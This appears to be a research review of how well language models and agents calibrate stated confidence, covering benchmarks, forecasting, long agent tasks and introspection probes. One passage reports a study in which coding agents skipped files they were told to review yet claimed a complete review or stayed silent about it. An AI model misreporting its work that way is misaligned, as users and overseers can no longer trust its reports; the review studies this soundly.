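The models were overconfident on the harder sets and underconfident on the easier ones. Psychologists have known of this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard–easy effect. Any overall figure for overconfidence therefore depends on the mix of questions. For example, someone who tested only on SciQ and SAT-EN would conclude that language models are underconfident.

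The logic puzzles show the effect most clearly because the same 86 questions were easy for some models and hard for others. Four models (o3, DeepSeek-R1, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash) got 96% right on average and stated 94% confidence. The other seven got 37% right and stated 78%. The groups differed by 59 points in accuracy but only 16 in confidence. Some individual models were further off than their group's average. o3 was underconfident, stating 82% and getting 97% right, while GPT-4o was overconfident, stating 86% and getting 36% right.

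On HaluEval, unlike the other sets, the researchers supplied an answer, told the model that the answer was its own, and asked for the probability that it was correct. About half of these answers were deliberate fabrications, so the 52% accuracy reflects the test's design rather than the models' ability. Average confidence ranged from 54% for o3, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02, to 96% for Claude Sonnet 4, with an ECE of 0.45.

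Michael and colleagues kept only the questions that all 11 models answered in a usable form, which cut the logic puzzles from 230 to 86. They also dropped 54 replies in which a model hedged with phrases such as "I'm not sure". Both choices could have removed cases where models were least certain, so overconfidence on the full sets might be somewhat lower. The study does not include AUROCs, but its calibration plots show accuracy rising strongly with confidence.

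### Varying difficulty with LifeEval

Michael and colleagues built their sixth question set, LifeEval, to vary difficulty without changing the subject, as happens when comparing science questions with logic puzzles. In a typical question, the model must guess the age at death of an American man who has lived to at least 25, then state how likely the guess is to be within five years of the truth. The questions vary the person's sex, the age already reached and the margin, which is 1, 5, 10 or 20 years.

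No particular man has to die for anyone to score the answer. The US Social Security Administration publishes the probability q_i that a person who reaches age i dies at that age. Multiplying the chances of surviving each year gives S_i, the probability of living from the person's current age to age i. For a guess g and a margin of r years, the true probability of being within the margin is

Σ S_i × q_i, summed over ages i from g − r to g + r.

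The best possible guess for each question sets a ceiling on this probability, and the researchers define difficulty as one minus the ceiling. The ceiling averaged 57% across the set. All but one model averaged between 53% and 55%, so they guessed ages almost as well as possible and differed mainly in how they judged those guesses.

With a one-year margin, the models' average confidence was 34%, but their guesses had a 10% chance of being right. With a 20-year margin, their average confidence was 81% and the chance of being right was 92%. The hard–easy effect therefore appears even when the kind of question stays the same.

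The researchers also fitted a line for each model to show how fast overconfidence rises with difficulty. Because the guesses were close to the ceiling, the slope is about 0 if confidence falls as fast as the true probability and about 1 if confidence doesn't change with difficulty.

| Model | Mean confidence | Mean true probability | ECE | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57% | 54% | 0.031 | 0.05 |
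| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% | 54% | 0.025 | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 53% | 55% | 0.040 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 55% | 0.085 | 0.60 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 80% | 53% | 0.267 | 1.00 |

Haiku 3 stated about the same confidence whether the margin was one year or twenty. The five models marketed as reasoning models had an average slope of 0.17, compared with 0.73 for the other six. The correlation between stated confidence and the true probability averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the others.

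Some models may have done well on LifeEval partly because they remembered the Social Security tables. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 read the models' written reasoning, and it found strong evidence of specific table values in 71% of the replies from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed such evidence in only one of 751 replies and still had an ECE of 0.04, so good results did not require the tables. The hard–easy effect also persisted in replies that showed no sign of the tables.

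### Is the effect only a statistical artifact?

Whenever confidence varies less than accuracy, overconfidence has to increase with difficulty. If accuracy drops by 59 points from one group to another and confidence drops by 16, overconfidence increases by 43 points whatever the cause. Michael and colleagues think the simplest explanation of the effect is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it moves toward the average.

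Even a perfectly calibrated model can show the effect. Let p be the true chance of success on a task, and let C be a calibrated confidence based on incomplete information about p. Tasks with confidence C succeed at rate C, so the covariance of C and p equals Var(C). A straight line that predicts C from p then has a slope of Var(C) / Var(p), and overconfidence rises with difficulty at the rate

1 − Var(C) / Var(p).

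This slope is zero only if the confidence captures every difference in difficulty. Model A, which was calibrated but gave every task the same confidence, has the maximum slope of 1, as does Haiku 3 on LifeEval. The hard–easy effect alone is therefore evidence of missing resolution, not of miscalibration.

This explanation covers much of the evidence, but not all. It assumes that the model lacks information about difficulty, but LifeEval questions include the margin. A model that states the same confidence for a margin of one year as for a margin of twenty isn't using that information. Noise also doesn't explain average overconfidence, because calibrated confidence matches the success rate on average. On LifeEval, the six non-reasoning models stated 67% when the true figure was 53%.

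Both results could occur if a model's stated confidence shrinks toward its success rate on a different, easier mix of tasks. A model that was right nine times in ten on that mix would then be overconfident on any hard test. This might explain part of the coding agents' overconfidence, since most of their patches failed, but nobody has tested the explanation on them.

Luck can't explain these results. If a tester sorts questions by how often models answer them correctly, some will land in the "hard" group because of chance errors, and confidence will look too high on them. But with 86 questions, chance typically moves a model's accuracy by about five points, far less than the differences on the logic puzzles, and LifeEval calculates difficulty from the life tables without using outcomes.

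### Ratings of effort and ability

If confidence responds too little to difficulty, asking models a different question might work better. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) took this idea from psychological research on how people judge a situation. They gave 12 models 38 tasks in eight domains, from coding to moral judgment, with an average of 400 questions per domain at each of two difficulty levels. After answering, the model rated seven things from 1 to 10: effort, understanding, ability, pleasantness, self-esteem, relevance to its goals and, always last, confidence. The prompt did not define these terms.

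Ratings of effort and ability usually distinguished successes from failures better than confidence did, with low effort predicting success. On the standard tasks, the best rating for each model beat confidence by an average of 10.1 points of AUROC for proprietary models and 8.4 for open ones. On the hard tasks, the gains were 6.7 and 8.9 points. These figures somewhat overstate the advantage of the other ratings, because confidence is one of the seven ratings compared, so the best rating can never score below it.

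A second analysis avoids most of that problem by measuring what each rating adds to a prediction that already uses confidence. Effort added the most overall, especially for open models, while pleasantness, self-esteem and goal relevance added almost nothing. Combining all seven ratings with gradient boosting, a trained predictor, raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17, depending on the models and the difficulty. Averaging the ratings instead lowered it by 0.07 to 0.12, so the benefit depends on having past outcomes to train on.

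Effort ratings predicted success best on tasks that require reasoning. On tasks that mainly require recall, confidence and ability did better, which makes sense because a wrong fact can come to mind as easily as a right one. Effort ratings partly reflect the kind of task, since models reported more effort on tasks that call for slow, deliberate reasoning. But effort was also most often the best predictor when the researchers analyzed each domain separately, and it still predicted success after they controlled for text length and outside ratings of task difficulty. Larger models reported less effort than smaller ones on the same tasks, so the ratings depend on the model as well as the question.

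Bhattacharyya and colleagues also report that effort is better calibrated than confidence. This result is harder to interpret because an effort rating of 3 out of 10 is not an estimate of the chance of success, so its calibration depends on how the researchers rescale it. Their finding that effort had the highest resolution is more useful. Asking for confidence in a better way can also close the gap for some models. On a subset of tasks, asking GPT-5.2 mini for its four best guesses with a confidence for each gave an AUROC of 0.89, the same as its plain ability rating. For the two open models in that comparison, effort still did much better than every confidence prompt.

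Ratings made before answering can also help a model decide which questions to answer. On the hard tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 28% of the time when it had to answer every question. When it could abstain, it was right on 32% of the questions it chose to answer. This rose to 35% when it first thought about its confidence and 39% when it first thought about the effort required. Gemini 3.0 Flash hardly benefited (52.4% against 53.0% with effort). Its ratings before answering were informative, but it rarely abstained when they were poor.

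### What developers measure

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also uses abstention to measure factual reliability. It reports results on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge in 41 topics that models take without web access. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the chance of being right is above one half. Abstaining is therefore a crude report of low confidence, since the model can only answer or abstain.

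Opus 5 had an average score of 0.49. It gave 11% more right answers than Claude Opus 4.8 and 6% more wrong ones. If those are percentage points, its abstention rate was 17 points lower, but the figures can't show whether it knew more or was just more willing to answer.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its score was slightly lower but within the margin of error, so the extra right and wrong answers must have roughly cancelled out. If the two models otherwise knew the same things, Mythos 5.1 was right about half the time on the additional questions it attempted, the rate at which answering scores no better than abstaining.

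The system card for Opus 5 also has a test called "Overconfidence", which measures whether the model reads the documentation before running an unfamiliar command. Opus 5 scored close to the maximum. Elsewhere, Anthropic reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of, so a model that is careful with commands can evidently still overstate its confidence in its answers. Neither test has the model state a probability that could be compared with its success rate.

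### Underconfidence in forecasting

Forecasts can also be checked once the events are over. FutureSearch's *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* describes forecasts by an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6. In October 2025 the agent had to estimate the chance that New York City's mayoral election would draw more than 1.3 million ballots. It multiplied the 1.1 million ballots in the primary by the usual ratio of 1.22 and got 1.34 million. It then called the ratio "unstable across cycles" and forecast a 25% chance, but more than two million people voted.

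The agent also described how the UN Security Council could adopt a ceasefire resolution, but gave an 8% chance that it would do so by the end of the year. The Council adopted one in November by the route the agent had described. FutureSearch suggests that the agent backs away from conclusions it finds too extreme.

The agent was underconfident relative to its own analysis, but overconfident judged by the outcome alone, because a forecast of 8% that something will happen is also a forecast of 92% that it won't. In the election case, the agent estimated that turnout would be only slightly above the threshold, which would justify a forecast a little over 50% but hardly one of 25%.

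The examples can't show how common the problem is, because they come from an audit of 130 of the agent's worst forecasts. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of 500 events. About 50 of them will happen, each with a Brier penalty of 0.81, and those 50 will be the forecaster's worst-scoring forecasts. The audit also found an error in the other direction, where the agent gave an 85% chance to a large fall in the Argentine peso that did not occur.

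ConfidenceBench tested the same model more systematically. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question, including the unknowable ones, where the better models tended to state 25% confidence but guessed right more often. Researchers could check whether the same holds for forecasts on a larger set, such as the 1,515 resolved yes-or-no questions in Epoch AI's *BTF-3*. The headline score in *BTF-3*, a Brier-type average, doesn't separate calibration from resolution.

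## Can agents predict and judge their own success on long tasks?

An agent's task can take dozens of steps, and a single bad step can ruin the result. Suppose a task needs 50 steps, and each succeeds with probability 0.98 if the earlier ones did. The chance that the whole task succeeds is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36.4%. At 0.99 per step it would be 60.5%, so overestimating each step's chance of success by one percentage point means overestimating the whole task's chance by 24 points.

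Real agents can do better than these odds because they see error messages, search results and the output of their own tests, and can go back to fix mistakes. The same feedback should help them judge how the work is going. But they usually can't see the tests used to grade their work, and passing their own tests shows only that the work does what those tests check.

An agent's closing report doesn't reliably show whether it completed the task. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested 12 models as coding agents and found that they left at least one file they were supposed to review unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final response either claimed a complete review or did not mention the unread files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read everything.

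A confidence stated partway through a task can refer to the current step or to the whole task, and the difference matters. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes three ways to turn step-by-step confidences into one number for a run: taking the last, the average or the lowest. If each confidence were the chance that one step is right, all three methods would give 0.98 in the example above, but the run's true chance of success is 36%. Hathidara avoids this problem by defining the confidence at every step as the probability that the whole task will succeed. Most of the experiments below also use that definition.

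### Predictions before starting

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) first tested models on single-step tasks, the 1,140 Python problems in the BigCodeBench benchmark. Each model read a problem and estimated the probability that it would solve it in one attempt. The prompt warned that wrongly predicting success could lead to "a very costly mistake". The model wrote the code in a separate run. The researchers turned off hidden reasoning so that models could not solve a problem before predicting whether they would.

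Every model was overconfident, despite the warning. Overconfidence fell steadily as general capability rose within the Claude family, but not among OpenAI's GPT models or Meta's Llama models. Most models ranked the problems better than chance. Most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several of the GPT and Llama models, but Claude was again the only family whose AUROC rose with capability.

The newest models in that study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but more recent work still finds overconfidence on average. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models read a description of a command-line task and predicted their success before acting. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on an easier benchmark and by 15 on a harder one. The gaps were larger for two small models, at 22 and 24 points for Tmax-9B and 38 and 41 for Qwen3.5-9B. All three models lowered their predictions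 on the harder benchmark, but by less than their success rates fell, which is the hard–easy effect again.

### Declining work that would lose money

Barkan and colleagues then tested whether models could learn from their results. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. The model earned $1 if it accepted a contract and its code worked, lost $1 if the code failed, and earned nothing if it declined. It stated its chance of success and its decision in the same reply, and could see all its earlier contracts and results.

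The researchers drew the solvable half of the contracts from 271 problems that every model in the original group had solved, and the unsolvable half from 193 that every model had failed. They used all 2⁹ = 512 possible sequences of solvable and unsolvable contracts. For GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5, which were released later, they replaced the problems that didn't fit this pattern. This design left out the 676 problems that only some models could solve. A model could therefore do well by recognizing problems that are hard for any model, without knowing anything about its own particular abilities.

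Let h be the share of solvable contracts that a model accepts and f the share of unsolvable ones. Then

expected profit per contract = ½h − ½f.

A model that accepts every contract earns nothing on average, as does one that declines every contract. A model with perfect foresight earns 50 cents per contract offered. Suppose a model, like Model B, gives high confidence to 75% of the solvable contracts and 12.5% of the unsolvable ones. If it accepts only the high-confidence contracts, it earns (0.75 − 0.125) / 2, or about 31 cents per contract offered. Its AUROC is the same whether it accepts only these contracts or all of them, because its confidence ranks the contracts the same way.

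This is roughly how the successful models improved. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the offers, the share a perfect predictor would accept, and its profits rose although its AUROC did not. Profits also rose substantially for the other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, with only slight gains in AUROC. GPT-4.1's AUROC improved slightly, but it hardly changed how many contracts it accepted, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. Even after repeated failures, every model's average predicted success rate stayed above the true rate of 50%.

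The models were told to decline contracts they weren't confident about and to treat a failure on an accepted contract as a sign of overconfidence. The experiment therefore shows that some models can follow this advice when they see their results, but not that they would become more cautious without the advice.

### Were the decisions rational?

The models' decisions were roughly consistent with their stated chances of success, so the mistake was in their estimates. If a model puts its chance at 80%, accepting makes sense because its expected earnings are $0.80 − $0.20, or 60 cents. But if the true chance is 50%, it earns nothing on average.

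To test this, Barkan and colleagues grouped the contracts by how much money the model had when it received the offer. Within each group they looked for a threshold that separated the contracts it accepted from those it declined. Nearly all decisions fitted such a threshold. They then worked out how much the model valued each amount of money w, its utility u(w). If p is the threshold, a model whose chance of success is exactly p should be indifferent between accepting and declining:

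p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w).

Every model's utility rose with money, as it should for a rational agent trying to make a profit. However, this part of the test could hardly fail. Rearranging the equation gives

u(w + 1) − u(w) = [(1 − p) / p] × [u(w) − u(w − 1)],

so each extra dollar is worth (1 − p)/p times as much as the one before. For any threshold strictly between 0 and 1, that factor is positive, and utility must rise. The better evidence of rationality is that the models applied a consistent threshold. But even this is weaker than it looks, because the format required each model to write its estimate just before its decision.

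The factor is below 1 when the threshold is above 50%, which Barkan and colleagues interpret as risk aversion. It explains how a small drop in stated confidence could produce a large drop in accepted contracts. But Sonnet 3.5 may instead have learned to discount its own numbers without learning to state lower ones. If half of the contracts it rates at 70% succeed, then 70% is the right threshold for a risk-neutral model. Both explanations predict the same choices in this experiment. A further experiment could help distinguish them by correcting the inflated numbers before showing them to the model, then checking whether its threshold moves toward 50%.

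### Estimates during the work

Suppose that at every step an agent stated the true probability of success given everything it had seen so far. Its average confidence across all tasks would then stay equal to the success rate from start to finish, because any expected rise or fall would already be in the earlier estimate. The individual estimates would spread out as evidence came in:

variance of later estimates = variance of earlier estimates + average squared change.

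Because a calibrated model's separation of successes from failures depends on how much its confidence varies, the separation could only improve with time.

Barkan and colleagues' last experiment fell far short of this ideal. Ten models, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, worked on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with up to 70 tool calls per task. After every call, the model estimated its chance of eventually fixing the bug, and it gave one more estimate after submitting its work. If a model finished early, the researchers carried its last estimate forward so that they compared the same tasks at every step.

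All ten models were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more so as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. In the coding experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, however, average confidence fell during the work. For the Sonnet models, AUROC rose in the early steps and then dropped below its starting value. They quickly became more confident on tasks they went on to solve, but their confidence on tasks they went on to fail slowly caught up. AUROC recovered for several Sonnet models when they reviewed their submitted work. For the OpenAI models, AUROC rose during the work, except for GPT-5.1 with reasoning turned on. Only four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, ranked tasks significantly better after submission than after the first tool call.

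The four reasoning models that Barkan and colleagues tested (o1, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) did no better than the others and sometimes did worse, although the researchers had expected them to do better. This finding rests on models at least a year old.

*EmbodiedMonitor*, from November 2026, tested eight models as agents acting in an environment. Before starting, the models generally expected near-complete success. Their forecasts of the final result became more accurate as they worked, but were still too high when the run ended. Their judgments of how much they had already done got worse, and in the later stages they overestimated the completed share of the task by between 10.6 and 22.0 percentage points.

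The most encouraging recent result comes from *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which tested five open-weight models, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, on three sets of difficult web research questions. The agents could search the web and read pages, and they stated a confidence from 0 to 100 at each step. At the end of a run, their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.85. The AUROC was no higher than 0.60 halfway through a run and still below 0.70 at 90% of the way.

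The agents' stated confidence was still far too high. It averaged 77% at the midpoint and 65% at the end, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. The ECE at the end was 0.34, about the same as the gap between average confidence and the success rate, so the agents were overconfident across nearly the whole scale. Someone could use their final confidence to decide which answers to check first, but not as the probability that an answer is correct.

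Li and colleagues explain the late improvement by "path switching", in which an agent gives up on one line of search and tries another. In one example, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches. The first three were unproductive, but the fourth led it to Francis L. Bartels, and its confidence rose to 95%. The agent's early ratings applied to searches it later abandoned.

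Agents switched paths at least once in 87% of runs on BrowseComp, a set of web-browsing questions in English, and 8.5 times on average. The correlation between confidence and correctness was below 0.15 before the last switch and between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it. The pattern held among questions of similar difficulty, but steps after the last switch are also closer to the end of the run, when the agent has seen more, which may explain some of the increase. A fairer test would compare steps before and after the last switch that are equally far from the end of the run.

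A comparison with command-line tasks gives the explanation some support. Agents switched paths less often on these tasks, perhaps because commands change files and earlier choices are harder to undo. Halfway through the tasks, the AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.78 for the three models tested, higher than in web research. But command-line tasks differ from web research in other ways, and only 89 were tested.

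For web research, it seems better to wait until the end of a run before acting on the agent's stated confidence. When confidence was below 80% at the midpoint, 68% of runs went on to fail, only slightly more than the 62% failure rate across all runs. Runs with confidence below 80% at the end had failed 95% of the time, but they made up fewer than half of all failures. Li and colleagues also compared restarting after a low final confidence with pausing to reflect whenever confidence dropped during a run. For the same number of steps, restarting gave more accurate answers with both models they tested on all three question sets.

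### Searching the web and running code

The kind of tool an agent uses may also affect its confidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, in three conditions: without tools, with tools it had only been told how to use, and with tools it had been trained to use. The model could search for answers to factual questions or run Python code for mathematics problems. To make the comparison fair, the researchers compared its average confidence on the questions it got wrong in all three conditions.

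| Questions | Tool | No tools: accuracy, confidence when wrong | Tools by instruction | Tools after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 15.5%, 0.879 | 34.3%, 0.901 | 43.1%, 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 18.7%, 0.859 | 22.4%, 0.911 | 27.4%, 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 12.2%, 0.968 | 4.4%, 0.915 | 18.2%, 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 15.7%, 0.968 | 5.8%, 0.904 | 19.8%, 0.879 |
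| MATH-500 | Code | 63.4%, 0.971 | 48.6%, 0.913 | 77.0%, 0.890 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and running code made it less confident. Both differences between no tools and trained tool use were statistically significant.

Xuan and colleagues suggest that the cause is the feedback each tool provides. Faulty code often produces an error message, but a search engine nearly always returns something, and a page that shares words with the question can look like support for a wrong answer. Searching may also make the agent more confident regardless of what it finds.

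The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The model used search only on factual questions and code only on mathematics, so the effect might come from the questions instead of the tools. Giving an agent a search engine for the mathematics problems would help separate the two. The code results are also only a relative success, since the trained agent still reported about 87% to 89% confidence in its wrong answers.

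Search also made more answers right, so higher confidence in wrong answers doesn't necessarily mean worse calibration overall. On Natural Questions, the model without tools was right 15.5% of the time. If its 88% confidence on wrong answers was typical of all its answers, it was overconfident by about 72 points. The trained search agent had an ECE of 0.528, equivalent to about 53 points, so search probably improved calibration. On HotpotQA, the same calculation gives about 67 points without tools, and the ECE with search was 0.699, which is almost no change.

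Xuan and colleagues trained models of up to 7 billion parameters to report better confidence, but they compared tools using only one small model from 2024. Newer agents can behave differently. In the web research experiment, agents' confidence at the end of a run was on average 6 points lower than its average over the first 70% of the run when their answer was wrong, and 15 points higher when it was right. These agents were still overconfident, but searching did not always make them more confident.

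### Predicting success from the whole run

In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) estimated an agent's success with a separate predictor instead of the agent's own statement. They trained it on records of complete runs, using 48 features that summarize the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens at every step. The features cover how these probabilities change between steps, how much they vary within a step, the first and last steps, and the number and length of the steps. A logistic regression then converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability that the run succeeded.

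They kept the predictor simple because records of agent runs are expensive to collect, and they had at most 500 per question set. A version that drops unhelpful features did best. The table compares it with the agent's own stated confidence on factual questions (SimpleQA), graduate-level science (GPQA) and expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE).

| Question set | Stated confidence: ECE | Stated confidence: AUROC | Predictor: ECE | Predictor: AUROC |
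|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.121 | 0.655 | 0.068 | 0.752 |
| GPQA | 0.454 | 0.593 | 0.102 | 0.706 |
| HLE | 0.656 | 0.614 | 0.031 | 0.644 |

ECE improved so much partly because the predictor had learned from outcomes on similar questions, while the stated confidence was uncorrected. Correcting the stated confidence using the same outcomes could also have removed much of its calibration error. AUROC is a fairer comparison because such a correction would normally leave it unchanged. The predictor's AUROC was clearly better on SimpleQA and GPQA but only slightly better on HLE, where the difference was little more than the variation between repeated experiments.

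The predictor's calibration also depends on its training data. When Zhang and colleagues trained it on a different question set, MMLU-Pro, and applied it to HLE, it ranked attempts as well as a predictor trained on HLE itself (AUROC 0.645), but its probabilities were much less accurate (ECE 0.504 against 0.031), as one would expect when a predictor moves to much harder questions. A version trained on seven question sets together transferred better. On GAIA, a new set of 165 assistant tasks, its ECE was 0.118, slightly better than that of a predictor trained on GAIA (0.142), although its AUROC was lower (0.647 against 0.686).

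Zhang and colleagues used models such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and the trajectory predictor's advantage over stated confidence may not hold for newer ones. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, the AUROC of final stated confidence on HLE was between 0.74 and 0.86, well above the 0.61 in the table and above the trajectory predictor's 0.64. Classifiers that combined stated confidence with token probabilities did no better than stated confidence alone. The comparison is indirect because the two groups used different tools and selections of HLE questions, and the classifiers did not use the same 48 features. Still, the results suggest that anyone building such a predictor should first check how much it improves on the agent's final stated confidence.

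Classifiers that read a model's internal activations may predict success better than the 48-feature method. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) compared the two approaches using three older coding models of up to 14 billion parameters on three kinds of task. On average, AUROC was about 0.55 for a simple token-probability score, 0.70 for the 48-feature method and 0.76 for a classifier that read the activations each time the agent chose an action. The comparison did not include stated confidence.

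### Chess with a hidden royal piece

*Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) tests how an agent acts on a belief about something it can't see. It uses a variant of chess in which a player can secretly transfer royal status from the king to another piece, and capturing the opponent's royal piece wins the game. On every turn, the model chose a move and gave the probability that each of the opponent's pieces was royal. When the model captured a piece, the probability it had given for that piece was therefore also its confidence that the capture would win.

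Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made 62 captures in which it had rated the piece at least 50% likely to be royal. If those estimates had been calibrated, at least 31 of the pieces would have been royal on average, but only one was. The result was consistent across two batches of games, with none of 22 pieces royal in one batch and one of 40 in the other.

A better player might not have found the royal piece either. None of the predictors Joshi tried, including one with access to the game's internal state, reliably beat a uniform guess against this opponent once the royal piece could move. But when nobody can tell where the royal piece is, a calibrated player gives each candidate a low probability. The model could also see which pieces were exposed, and an exposed piece is less likely to be royal. At the moment of capture, the model's Brier score was 0.145, compared with 0.020 for spreading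 the probability evenly over the opponent's remaining pieces.

Flash-Lite was also the worst-calibrated of the 15 models in ConfidenceBench, so the result may mostly reflect a general weakness of this model. Joshi disagrees, arguing that a generally overconfident model would do badly everywhere, whereas about 99% of the excess Brier score came from the high-confidence captures. That argument is weak because the Brier score squares the errors. A wrong estimate of 0.7 adds 0.49, compared with only 0.01 for a wrong estimate of 0.1, so a few confident errors will dominate the score of almost any overconfident model.

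Other models did better, but on very few captures:

| Model | Correct high-confidence captures | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1 of 62 | 0.3% to 8.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 of 14 | 4% to 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7 of 24 | 15% to 49% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, longer replies allowed | 4 of 10 | 17% to 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 8 | 22% to 79% |

The counts for Gemini 3.1 Pro are compatible with good calibration and with severe overconfidence.

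Flash-Lite's captures often had little to do with its stated beliefs. When it had named at least two candidates for the royal piece, 74% of its captures took a piece it hadn't named. In one game it gave a 70% chance that the royal piece was on one square and 20% that it was on another, then captured a piece on a third square for ordinary tactical reasons. That piece was the royal one, and the model won.

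## What does a model draw on when it states a confidence?

When a model gives a patch a 92% chance of working, the number could come from several sources. It might come from imitating how people express confidence, in which case it should vary with the tone and wording of the conversation and tend toward values people often write, such as 90 or 95. It might reflect how hard the question would look to anyone, in which case two models with different strengths would give it similar ratings. Or it might depend on the model's own state, such as how strongly its knowledge supports one answer over the alternatives, in which case two models' ratings should differ where their knowledge differs.

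These accounts can all be partly true, but only access to its own state gives a model an advantage over an outside observer. An outside observer can also judge whether a question looks hard, by reading it or asking another model.

### Telling the accounts apart

One way to test whether a model's confidence reflects its own abilities is to exchange its ratings with another model's. Suppose two models each answer 50 history questions and 50 chemistry questions. The first gets 90% of the history and 30% of the chemistry right, and the second does the reverse. If each states 0.9 for its strong subject and 0.3 for its weak one, each model's ratings rank its own outcomes with an AUROC of 0.8125, the same as Model B's. Exchanging the ratings lowers the AUROC to 0.1875 for both models. If both models only rated how hard each question looks, the exchange would make no difference.

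Models mostly get the same questions wrong, so the test works best on questions that only some of them get right. On the logic puzzles that Michael and colleagues used, models that did well were more confident than models that did poorly, which weakly suggests that confidence doesn't depend on apparent difficulty alone. But confidence differed much less than accuracy did, and some of the difference in confidence could reflect the models' general habits in stating confidence.

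Another test compares the model with a classifier that sees only the question and was trained on the model's past results. If adding the stated confidence doesn't improve the classifier's predictions, an observer with a good record of those results learns nothing new from the self-report. A crude classifier makes this test too easy to pass, because it misses much of what can be predicted from the question. An observer with a copy of the model, however, could reproduce any rating it gives, so whether a self-report is privileged information depends on the observer.

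Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for demonstrating introspection. The task must not be solvable from cues in the input, and success must require the model to represent its own processing, not just do the task well. They re-examined two well-known kinds of experiment. In one, models predicted labels derived from their own activations, but classifiers given only the input predicted the labels equally well. In the other, models had to detect when researchers had tampered with their activations, but could not reliably distinguish tampering from changes to the input. Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, reviewed a year of tampering experiments and called the results "fairly messy".

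A game in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) is harder to solve from the input. The model gets a question it has answered before and feedback on whether its answer was right, but not the answer itself. It should repeat a right answer and change a wrong one, so it has to work out what it would have answered.

### A classifier that reads only the question

Ghosh and colleagues trained classifiers, or probes, on the activations of small Qwen2.5 models just before each answer began, to predict whether repeated answers would disagree. As a question-only baseline, they trained a simple classifier on the words in the prompt, giving more weight to rarer words.

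In 12 of 24 combinations of model and question set, the probe did not beat the word-based classifier at the first layer where the probe became useful. For factual recall, this happened in 9 of 11 combinations. The averages below are calculated from Ghosh and colleagues' results.

| Questions | Word-based AUROC | Probe AUROC, first useful layer | Probe AUROC, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
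| Mathematics | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.79 |

An early internal signal of uncertainty can therefore reflect little more than which words the question contains. Later layers seem to add information, since the best probe beat the word-based classifier in all 24 combinations. But choosing the best of 21 layers on the same questions used to score the probe inflates its score, and this comparison used at most 100 questions per combination. The probe's advantage is more convincing for grade-school arithmetic problems, where the word-based classifier's AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.63.

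These results are about probes, but the same baseline would be useful for stated confidence. The closest evidence is from Bhattacharyya and colleagues, who controlled for text length and outside ratings of difficulty and found that models' effort ratings still predicted success.

### Do models act on their confidence?

If a stated confidence reflects the model's own state, it should help predict what the model does next. Kumaran and colleagues tested this by letting models decline to answer. They first gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B 1,000 hard factual questions with four options each, with declining not yet allowed. They recorded the token probability of the chosen option, adjusted using a separate set of questions. They then showed each model its own answer and asked it to choose one of ten confidence ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

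The models then received the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt included a call for caution and a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, modestly higher than the 63.7% it scored when it had to answer every question.

Models' confidence, recorded before they had the option to abstain, predicted which questions they would decline. For GPT-4o, token-based confidence had about ten times as large an effect on abstention as question difficulty, defined by how often GPT-4o answered the question correctly over 20 runs. The effect of confidence was also far larger than the effects of the question's wording and of how closely Wikipedia text matched the question.

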